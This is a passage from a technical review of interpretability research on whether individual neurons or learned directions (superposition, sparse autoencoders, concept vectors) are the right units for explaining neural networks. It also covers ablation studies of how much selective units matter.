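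More than 30 years later, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much a combination of units improves on the best single unit. They first noted that the last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units and the Broden data set has 1,197 labelled concepts, so most concepts cannot have a unit to themselves.

For each concept, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer, so that the weighted sum would mark the pixels where the concept appears. They also learned weights for the simpler task of recognizing whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. They then compared the weighted sum with the best single unit on held-out images. In the pixel task, the weighted sum did at least as well as the best unit for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. In the recognition task, it did so for between 85% and 90% of concepts in every layer.

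These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a single unit is itself a combination, so the learned combination should lose only when the learning goes wrong. The losses did mostly involve concepts with few examples or very small objects. The size of the gain is more informative. Combinations improved the average score in the pixel task by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without them.

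However, a concept needed only some of the layer's units. In the last convolutional layer, pixel scores peaked with eight units for materials and object parts and 16 for whole objects, but 128 for colours. Concepts also shared units. About 15% of first-layer units were the best single unit for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task. Some of this sharing is easy to understand. For example, a unit that responds to the torsos of grazing animals helps to find sheep, cows and horses.

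Fong and Vedaldi also found that, for 82% of concepts in the last convolutional layer, the units that did better alone tended to get larger weights in the combination. So a researcher who studies units one by one learns something about the direction but misses much of what it can do.

In the same year, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the direction for stripes, they collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by a layer's activations. The concept activation vector points at right angles to the boundary, towards the stripes. They then calculated, for each photograph of a zebra, whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra":

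sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score) · (concept activation vector)

The concept's score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. To rule out chance, the team repeated the procedure with directions learned from random pictures. They found, for example, that stripes mattered for classifying zebras and red for classifying fire engines.

Unlike Net2Vec, this method provides evidence that directions affect what a network does. But it was compared with random concepts rather than the best single unit, so it does not show that directions work better than units. It also measures sensitivity to a small change, not importance under ablation. Both methods need labelled examples, so they find only concepts that someone has thought to look for.

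### Neurons with several meanings

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that features correspond to directions. They still worked mostly with neurons, though, and after thousands of hours studying InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, they believed that the typical neuron was understandable. They could write the weights of the model's curve detectors by hand and get units that behaved much like the originals.

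Other neurons could not be explained this way. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When the team generated images to activate it, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. These had nothing in common, which is evidence that the neuron does not detect some subtle visual property shared by all three. The team called such neurons polysemantic. They differ from neurons that respond to a logical combination of concepts. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes work by Mu and Andreas (2020) that found both kinds in vision models.

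Olah and colleagues also found a clue to why polysemantic neurons form. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. It had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still determine which of the two is present. They called this arrangement superposition.

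### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested this explanation in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network receives a list *x* of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the rectifier. Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on the more important features.

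With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

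Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let features A, B and C have directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The readout for a feature is the state's position along that feature's direction. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. The biases *b* are zero.

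| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for A, B, C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the rectifier removes the interference completely. When two are active, each reduces the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out and each reading is 0.

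Both neurons look polysemantic. Neuron 1 rises for A and falls for B and C, while neuron 2 rises for B and falls for C. Neuron 1 isn't a clean detector of A, even though it lies exactly along A's direction. Someone who looked only at its highest activations would call it an A detector and miss B and C.

This arrangement is worthwhile if the features are sparse enough. If each feature is independently on 5% of the time, the average squared error from interference is about 0.004. Giving A and B a dimension each and always guessing 5% for C has an error of about 0.048, or 12 times as much. If each feature is on half of the time, superposition has an error of 0.56, while dropping C has an error of only 0.25. *Toy Models of Superposition* found the same kind of switch in trained networks, and the change was abrupt.

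The rectifier is essential because in a linear network any overlap between two features, positive or negative, adds to the error, and storing more features than dimensions never helps. Real layers have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The interference between any two features can therefore be much smaller than 0.5.

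But storing features takes fewer neurons than computing with them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for many tasks, computing *m* outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. For these tasks, *n* neurons can therefore compute at most about *n*² outputs, however many features they can store.

Superposition also changes the earlier argument for distributed codes. In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), Chris Olah separates two meanings of "distributed", composition and superposition. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 neurons, one per coloured shape. A compositional code, with one neuron per colour and one per shape, needs eight, and what a network learns about green carries over to every green shape. A dense code needs only four binary neurons but gives up most of that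 generalization. So the generalization that Hinton and colleagues emphasized comes from composition, and the extra capacity comes from superposition. A network has to trade one against the other, though it can have some of both if only a few features are active at a time.

The features in these toy models were supplied by hand, and according to the paper it is very unclear how much of the behaviour carries over to real networks.

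### The stated reasons for leaving neurons

The papers that led the move away from neurons gave reasons to do with interpretation, and none argued that neurons are unimportant. Fong and Vedaldi argued that there are too few units for the concepts. Olah and colleagues argued that neurons with several meanings make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* added that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models.

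The most influential statement of this case came from Anthropic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. Their example was a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, goes further and says that individual neurons lack consistent relationships to network behaviour. However, the examples it gives show what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the network's behaviour.

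Bricken and colleagues first tried to make single neurons usable as units of explanation by training networks with very sparse activity. The neurons were still polysemantic, even in the extreme case where only one was active at a time, which makes superposition impossible.

A small calculation from the paper shows why training can favour a neuron with two meanings. Suppose a single neuron can be on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69.

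*Spectral Superposition* cites work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons form by accident, even though the network has room to give each feature its own neuron. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove that a network is storing extra features along hidden directions. To show that directions are better units of explanation than neurons, researchers have to find the directions and test them. Work on language models reopened this comparison in 2026.

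### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition helps a network only when features are sparse, each state of a layer should be the sum of a few directions from a much longer list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used this reasoning in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* to justify searching for these directions without labels, an old problem known as dictionary learning. Like Bricken and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first.

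The autoencoder computes a list of feature activations *f* from a layer's activations *x*, and then rebuilds *x* from them:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each *d* is a direction of length 1 in activation space, and the *b* terms are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activation, so training favors reconstructing each state with little total activation, and λ sets the balance between the two.

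The triangle shows how the penalty can pick out the right directions. Suppose the autoencoder is trained on many states in which only one of A, B or C is active. It could rebuild B from the neurons' axes, using −0.5 on the first and 0.87 on the second. Since feature activations can't be negative, this takes one feature pointing backwards along the first axis and another pointing forwards along the second, with a total activity of 1.37. A feature that points along B needs an activity of only 1. The same holds for C, so the total penalty is lower when the features point along A, B and C than when they point along the neurons' axes.

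Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation patterns, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They chose sparse autoencoders over stronger dictionary-learning methods because they worried that the stronger methods might recover features the model could not access. A sparse autoencoder resembles a layer of the model, so its ability to extract features should be similar.

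*Towards Monosemanticity* reported that several features, including one that responded to Arabic script, had specific causes and effects and did not correspond to any neuron. One author also rated 162 features and neurons, using examples from the whole range of their activity, and found the features substantially more interpretable. Using the whole range avoids the mistake of judging neurons by their top examples, but a single rater who had helped develop the method is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

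### A comparison with 481 people

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on a larger scale, with image networks. They recruited 481 people online for three experiments. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction and nine contrasting images, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each participant saw images for only neurons or only directions.

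The team found a matching direction for each of 80 neurons in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to break the whole layer's activity on those images into ten directions. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest. The factorization builds each state by adding up directions with no negative entries, whereas a sparse autoencoder can learn directions that point to impossible, negative activations.

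| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting images matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images matched by subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment tried to fix a flaw in the first. If the nine activating images show fish and the contrasting ones show monkeys, a participant can pick the new fish without knowing what the unit detects. When the team chose contrasting images of similar subjects, the gap between neurons and directions grew from about five percentage points to nine. They acknowledge that the control was only partly successful.

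Directions were easier to interpret than neurons in all three experiments, though people could often understand the neurons too. Assuming participants either recognized the pattern or guessed at random, they recognized it in about 52% of trials for neurons (a score of 76.2%) and about 70% for directions (85.1%), a sizeable improvement. Interpretability also rose with layer depth for directions, but the team found no reliable trend for neurons.

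Colin and colleagues also estimated how strongly the network's decisions depended on each neuron and direction, by multiplying its activity by the decision's sensitivity to it. In ResNet50 the directions and neurons did not differ significantly, and in VGG16 the directions mattered slightly more. So the directions were easier to understand but still relevant to the network's decisions, although this measure is not the same as ablation.

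ResNet50 was no more interpretable than VGG16 when people judged neurons, but it was significantly more interpretable when they judged directions. Its directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, which fits the idea that ResNet50 relies more on superposition.

The main limit is that the team derived each direction from images that a particular neuron already preferred, capturing the most common pattern among them. The experiments therefore show that a neuron's top images often mix patterns that a direction can separate, but they do not test a dictionary of directions learned from all of a layer's activity. A simpler method has given a similar result for a whole layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the principal components of AlexNet's activations, the directions along which they vary most, give more complete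 and interpretable explanations than neurons do.

### A theory of sparse dictionaries

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, try to explain why directions should work as units of explanation. They connect dictionary learning to the older debate about neural codes. On their account, both brains and artificial networks represent the world by adding up features. A neuron is selective if it lines up with a feature and has mixed selectivity if it does not.

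One argument for directions starts from Smolensky's 1990 definition, by which a network uses superposition if its representation of "A and B" is the sum of its representations of A and of B. In one illustration, an image network received pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball and of both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third. The sum of the first two pictures' pixels did not match the third picture in this way.

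The framework has three steps:

1. Under certain assumptions, a network that has learned a classification task perfectly must represent the hidden variables behind its data in a linear way. Its activations are then weighted sums of those variables.
2. If only a few of the variables are active at once, sparse coding can recover them from the sums, even if there are more variables than neurons.
3. Nobody knows the true variables of a real data set, so researchers have to check the result by testing whether people understand the recovered features.

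The second step relies on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With *N* possible features, of which at most *K* are active at once, recovery is likely to succeed if the number of neurons *M* satisfies

M > c × K × log(N/K)

where *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1, a layer of 4,096 neurons could hold a million features as long as no more than about 500 were active together.

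For the third step, Klindt and colleagues describe tests in which people try to find the word that doesn't belong in a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". Some of this evidence is older than sparse autoencoders. In 2015, people found the odd word 57% of the time in lists drawn from the original axes of word embeddings, and 71% of the time in lists drawn from sparse codes for the same embeddings.

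The first two steps do not yet fit together, because the theorem behind the first assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, while the second is needed only when it has fewer. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this. Until someone resolves it, the theory makes it plausible that sparse dictionaries find a real network's features, but does not guarantee it.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2026) extends the previous section's results on shared axes. Image networks matched each other and brain data better when they were compared using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Networks may therefore share more features than a comparison of their neurons shows.

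### Faults in the dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a layer perfectly, and the part it misses may matter. Bricken and colleagues' 4,096 features recovered about 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

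Part of the error comes from the autoencoder's design. In the triangle, when A and B are both fully active, the simple readout gives 0.5 for each. A slower search for the few features that best explain the state would give the correct value of 1 for each. No choice of weights and constants makes a single rectified sum give the correct value of A in every row of the table. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that, for this reason, sparse autoencoders in general fall short of the best possible recovery. The penalty on activity also makes the autoencoder underestimate the features' values, which newer designs are meant to correct.

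The features can depend on the researcher's choices. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger dictionary had three for different kinds of base64. This effect, called feature splitting, could mean that the larger dictionary captures finer detail, but it does not settle how many features the model has.

Feature absorption is a more serious problem for interpretation. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to stand for words beginning with a certain letter but failed to activate on some of those words. A feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short", because a feature for the word "short" already carries the information that it starts with S. The penalty encourages this because it favors lower total activity. Suppose the two features have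 directions at right angles and both should have an activity of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same state with an activity of 1.41. The description "starts with S" would then fit nearly every example a researcher looked at, but it would wrongly predict that the feature activates on "short".

Even repeating the training can change which features are found. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on a language model from different random starting points. Only about 30% of the features were shared. If features are the natural parts of a network, a reliable method should find mostly the same ones each time.

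Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built classifiers for 113 data sets and found that autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods applied to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect concepts in language models and to steer what the models write. Plain written instructions worked best for steering, and one of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it.

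These comparisons count against sparse autoencoders more than against directions, because the difference between two averages is a direction, and so are the weights of a linear classifier. The simple methods have the advantage of labelled examples of the concept, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without labels. Its remaining use is discovering concepts nobody has thought of, and success at that is harder to measure.

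People also find some dictionaries harder to understand than others. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested whether people could predict where a feature would activate in a new image. Features from vision models trained without labels, and from large general-purpose models, were consistently less interpretable than features from models trained with labels.

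### Concepts that are not lines

However researchers find a direction, it gives only one number, and some concepts need more. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. The models use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Friday.

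With seven days evenly spaced on a circle, moving forward a day is a turn of about 51 degrees, and Sunday leads back to Monday. No single direction captures this circular order. A direction that points at Monday, for example, gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value because they are equally far from Monday on either side. A sparse autoencoder might learn a separate, easily labeled feature for each day, but a list of these features would leave out the order, which the model uses for its calculation.

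An object's orientation raises a similar problem, since a full turn brings the object back to where it started. Klindt and colleagues accept that the linear account may be only approximate for such variables. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, but adds that sparse coding can still help find their local structure or the larger subspaces they occupy. For the days, two directions define the plane that contains the circle. The part to explain is then a small subspace, which is closer to the population view than to a list of separate features.

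Adding directions also loses information about which features belong to the same object. If a network represents a blue triangle and a red square by adding the directions for blue, triangle, red and square, it gets the same sum for a red triangle and a blue square. This resembles the superposition catastrophe, and Klindt and colleagues list it as an open problem. A network that can distinguish the two scenes must have more than those four directions, such as features for particular combinations of colour and shape, or separate subspaces for the two objects.

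## Does removing a selective unit do more damage?

Most of the evidence so far concerns what an observer can read from neurons, populations or directions, but a network may not use all of that information. If a network relies mostly on selective units, removing one should damage its performance more than removing a nonselective unit. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues reported that it does not. Much of the dispute since then has been about which kind of damage to measure.

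### Networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues started by asking a different question, why some networks generalize (do well on examples they have never seen) while others only memorize their training examples. They studied three image classifiers. The smallest had two hidden layers and learned to read handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The next was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The largest was a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

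To force networks to memorize, the team shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". Nothing in a picture predicts a shuffled label, so a network can learn it only by storing that example. The team expected this to use more of the network's capacity than learning a general rule would, making random damage more likely to hit something the network needs.

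The researchers tested the idea with cumulative ablation, setting more and more units to zero in random order and measuring accuracy as they went. Accuracy on the training pictures starts near 100% and ends at chance, so the important difference between networks is how soon it falls. Networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on true labels.

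Shuffled labels are artificial, so the team also trained 200 networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the size of the training steps. The five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures. A researcher could therefore use ablation to estimate how well a network generalizes without testing it on new examples.

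The team also examined dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step and so might make a network less dependent on any particular unit. MNIST networks trained with dropout kept their accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share switched off in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorizing network can withstand dropout by copying information to other units, but that training doesn't push it to make more copies than dropout requires.

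All these experiments removed units at random, so they show how much a network relies on its units in general, not whether it relies on the selective ones. Morcos and colleagues define a "single direction" as a unit or any weighted combination of units, but they ablated only along the units' own axes. To test other directions, they added random noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation, and found that memorizing networks were again more fragile. They never removed a weighted combination of units, so their results don't show whether the meaningful directions described in the previous section matter more than others.

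### Selectivity against importance

The evidence linking robustness to selectivity came from batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each unit's input to a standard average and spread. Convolutional networks trained with it were much more robust to ablation than networks trained without it, and their units had much lower class selectivity.

The units' mutual information with the class, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class, went up. Mutual information and selectivity can diverge because a unit that distinguishes every class can still have a low selectivity index, as an example in the first section showed.

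This raised the possibility that networks work better without selective units, so Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with its importance. To measure importance, they ablated each unit alone and recorded how much the network's error on new pictures rose. They compared the two measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the units rank in the same order on both, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

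In the MNIST network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The team repeated the analysis with mutual information in place of selectivity. Mutual information was also generally a poor guide to importance, although the results were slightly less consistent, with some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

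Engineers who shrink networks by deleting units had already found that the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights predicts well how much damage deleting that filter does. This sum was unrelated to class selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that explanations of networks based on such units might mislead. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, written for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) said that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing neurons. They used "selective" and "easily interpretable" interchangeably, but the experiments measured only selectivity for classes. A unit that responds to wheels is easy to describe, yet it may have a low class selectivity index, because cars, bicycles and tractors all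 have wheels. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that they did not test selectivity for such features, so their results do not show that interpretable units are unimportant.

### Damage to a few classes

Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They ablated single units in AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet18, and measured accuracy for each class as well as the average. In an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy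 for at least one class by more than 10 points.

This damage is hard to see in the average because averaging divides each class's loss by the number of classes. Suppose removing one unit lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 60 points and leaves the other 364 classes unharmed. Mean accuracy falls by 60/365, or 0.16 points. If removing a second unit lowers accuracy on every class by one point, mean accuracy falls by a full point, so by this measure the second unit is about six times as important. But someone who wants to find bedrooms would have little use for the network without the first unit, and would barely notice the loss of the second.

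Selective units have low average importance partly because they are selective. Setting a unit to zero changes nothing for pictures on which its activation is already zero. Removing a unit that is active for only one class can therefore damage performance only on that class, even if the network relies on the unit heavily to recognize it.

This reply is much stronger for networks with hundreds of classes than for those with only a few. With ten classes, as in MNIST and CIFAR-10, a 60-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers mean accuracy by 6 points. That drop would be easy to notice, so averaging cannot explain why removing many highly selective units from those networks seemed to do so little damage.

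The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes also needs a baseline, because almost any change to a network will hurt some class more than the rest. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of activation space, as in the rotation experiment described earlier, and removed the new axes one at a time. Removing a unit usually did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction did, but the two differed very little in their effect on overall accuracy. This is good evidence that the network depends on particular units and that this dependence is specific to certain classes.

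There is only weak evidence that selectivity identifies the units that matter. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the worst-affected class. Barrett and colleagues, including Morcos, replied that the second relationship was significant but fairly weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant for every class.

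Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class a unit's removal will affect most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, using units from three copies of AlexNet trained from different random weights. On units from two further copies, its prediction was correct 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess.

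Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found the same split between a unit's own class and the rest. They deleted each of the 4,096 units in two late layers of AlexNet and did the same in VGG-19, using nearly the same selectivity index as Morcos and colleagues. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in the earlier AlexNet layer and −0.09 in the later one. VGG-19 gave similar figures. Deleting some of the selective units slightly improved performance.

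Kanda and colleagues then examined 597 units in AlexNet that were more selective than most and whose removal reduced the total error. Removing one typically raised the error for the unit's preferred category and lowered it for the others. A likely reason is that a unit that raises the network's score for "junco" also sometimes responds to other small birds, so the network makes fewer mistakes about those birds without it.

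Deleting a single unit had a very small effect, typically changing the network's error by about 0.05%. The test also used only the five pictures from each category that the network handled best, which made damage harder to detect. When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once, the networks that kept a mix of selective and unselective units performed best. If selective units were useless, a network with only unselective units should have done at least as well.

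### The units most important to a class

A researcher can also start with the units that a class depends on, rather than with selective units, and then check what they respond to. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this for VGG-16, a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. They removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked them by how much each removal hurt recognition of a given class. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the damage on new ones, so that luck in the ranking would not inflate the result.

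The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of removing groups of units. The ski resort score measures how well the network distinguishes ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing scores 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort score | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
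| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, these scores mean that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts when intact, 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty. Nearly all of its ability to recognize ski resorts depends on those twenty units, which make up 4% of the layer. The same was true of other scenes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class, the score for that class fell to 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

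Scenes share many of these units. Twenty units for each of 365 classes make 7,300 places on the lists, and the layer has only 512 units, so the average unit must be on about 14 lists. The units that were among the four most important for many classes also matched human concepts better than units that were important for one class or none. A snow detector, for example, is easy to describe and helps with every snowy scene, so it need not be very selective for any one class. In this network, interpretable units therefore tended to be important, which the class selectivity index could easily have missed.

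Bau and colleagues chose these units for their importance, so the experiment does not compare selective units with unselective ones. In another experiment that comes closer to this comparison, they removed units that matched trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 of these units eliminated more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Here the units' selectivity for a concept correctly predicted what the network would lose.

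### Copies and combinations

Testing units one at a time can hide their importance when they carry the same information. Suppose two units both output 1 for zebras and 0 for everything else, and the next layer detects a zebra whenever their sum is above 0.5. Removing one unit causes no mistakes because the sum for a zebra is still 1, but removing both stops the network from ever detecting a zebra. Each unit has an importance of zero when tested alone, although the network depends entirely on the pair.

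If removing units together does more damage than the single removals added together, that is a sign of such copies. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this result for pairs of units.

A network can also depend on units that have no selectivity. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe an example in which the class is the exclusive-or of two units, which is 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit is on half the time for both classes, so its selectivity and its mutual information with the class are both zero. Yet fixing either unit at zero reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

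Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation to avoid the problem of copies. They trained small fully connected networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged results over 35 to 50 networks of each kind. They ranked the units by several measures and removed them from either the top or the bottom. If a measure tracks importance, removing the highest-ranked units first should do more damage than removing units at random, and removing the lowest-ranked first should do less.

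One measure was mutual information. Another was a version of class selectivity that asks how different a unit's behaviour is for its most distinctive class from its behaviour overall:

selectivity = largest value, over all classes *y*, of D(activity given *y* ‖ activity overall)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for exactly one of them has a selectivity of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, but a mutual information of only 0.47 bits. A unit that is on for five of them has 1 bit of each. The first unit is therefore more selective but less informative about the class.

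When Amjad and colleagues ranked the units of a whole digit network together, they got much the same result as Morcos and colleagues. Removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. But when they ranked each layer separately, they found the opposite in most layers. Removing the most selective or informative units did the most damage, and removing the least informative did the least.

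This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In this invented case, importance is the accuracy lost, in points:

| Layer | Selectivity of its three units | Importance of the same units |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Late | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, removing a more selective unit does more damage, and the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all six units, it is −0.54. Real networks have both features that produce this pattern. Units in later layers are more selective, and removing them does less damage, because they are more redundant and because everything after the first layer depends on the general features computed there.

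The last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, which has 500 units, was clearly redundant. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network lost its ability to classify, even though 100 of those units were enough for full performance. Most of them would have seemed dispensable if tested one at a time.

Simpson's paradox cannot fully explain the 2018 result, because Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer separately. They found a negative relationship within the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network and none in the later ones. The two groups' results may differ because they used different networks. Amjad and colleagues did not study convolutional networks, and their results were less clear with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used by default in their convolutional networks. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020),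 a later review of the dispute, treats the cumulative ablations as evidence that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

Copies could also explain the negative relationship in early layers, if selective units there are easier to replace. Chen, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019). For each unit, they generated a picture that activated it strongly while keeping the average activity of the other units low. They measured the share of units in the same layer that responded to the picture even more strongly. A high share suggests that other units could replace the targeted unit.

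In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective units had more potential substitutes. This relationship weakened from layer to layer, similar to the pattern Morcos and colleagues had found. Chen and colleagues found no such relationship in a larger network trained on ImageNet. Their measure is also indirect, since a unit with generally large activations may respond strongly to a picture without carrying the same information as the unit it is supposed to replace.

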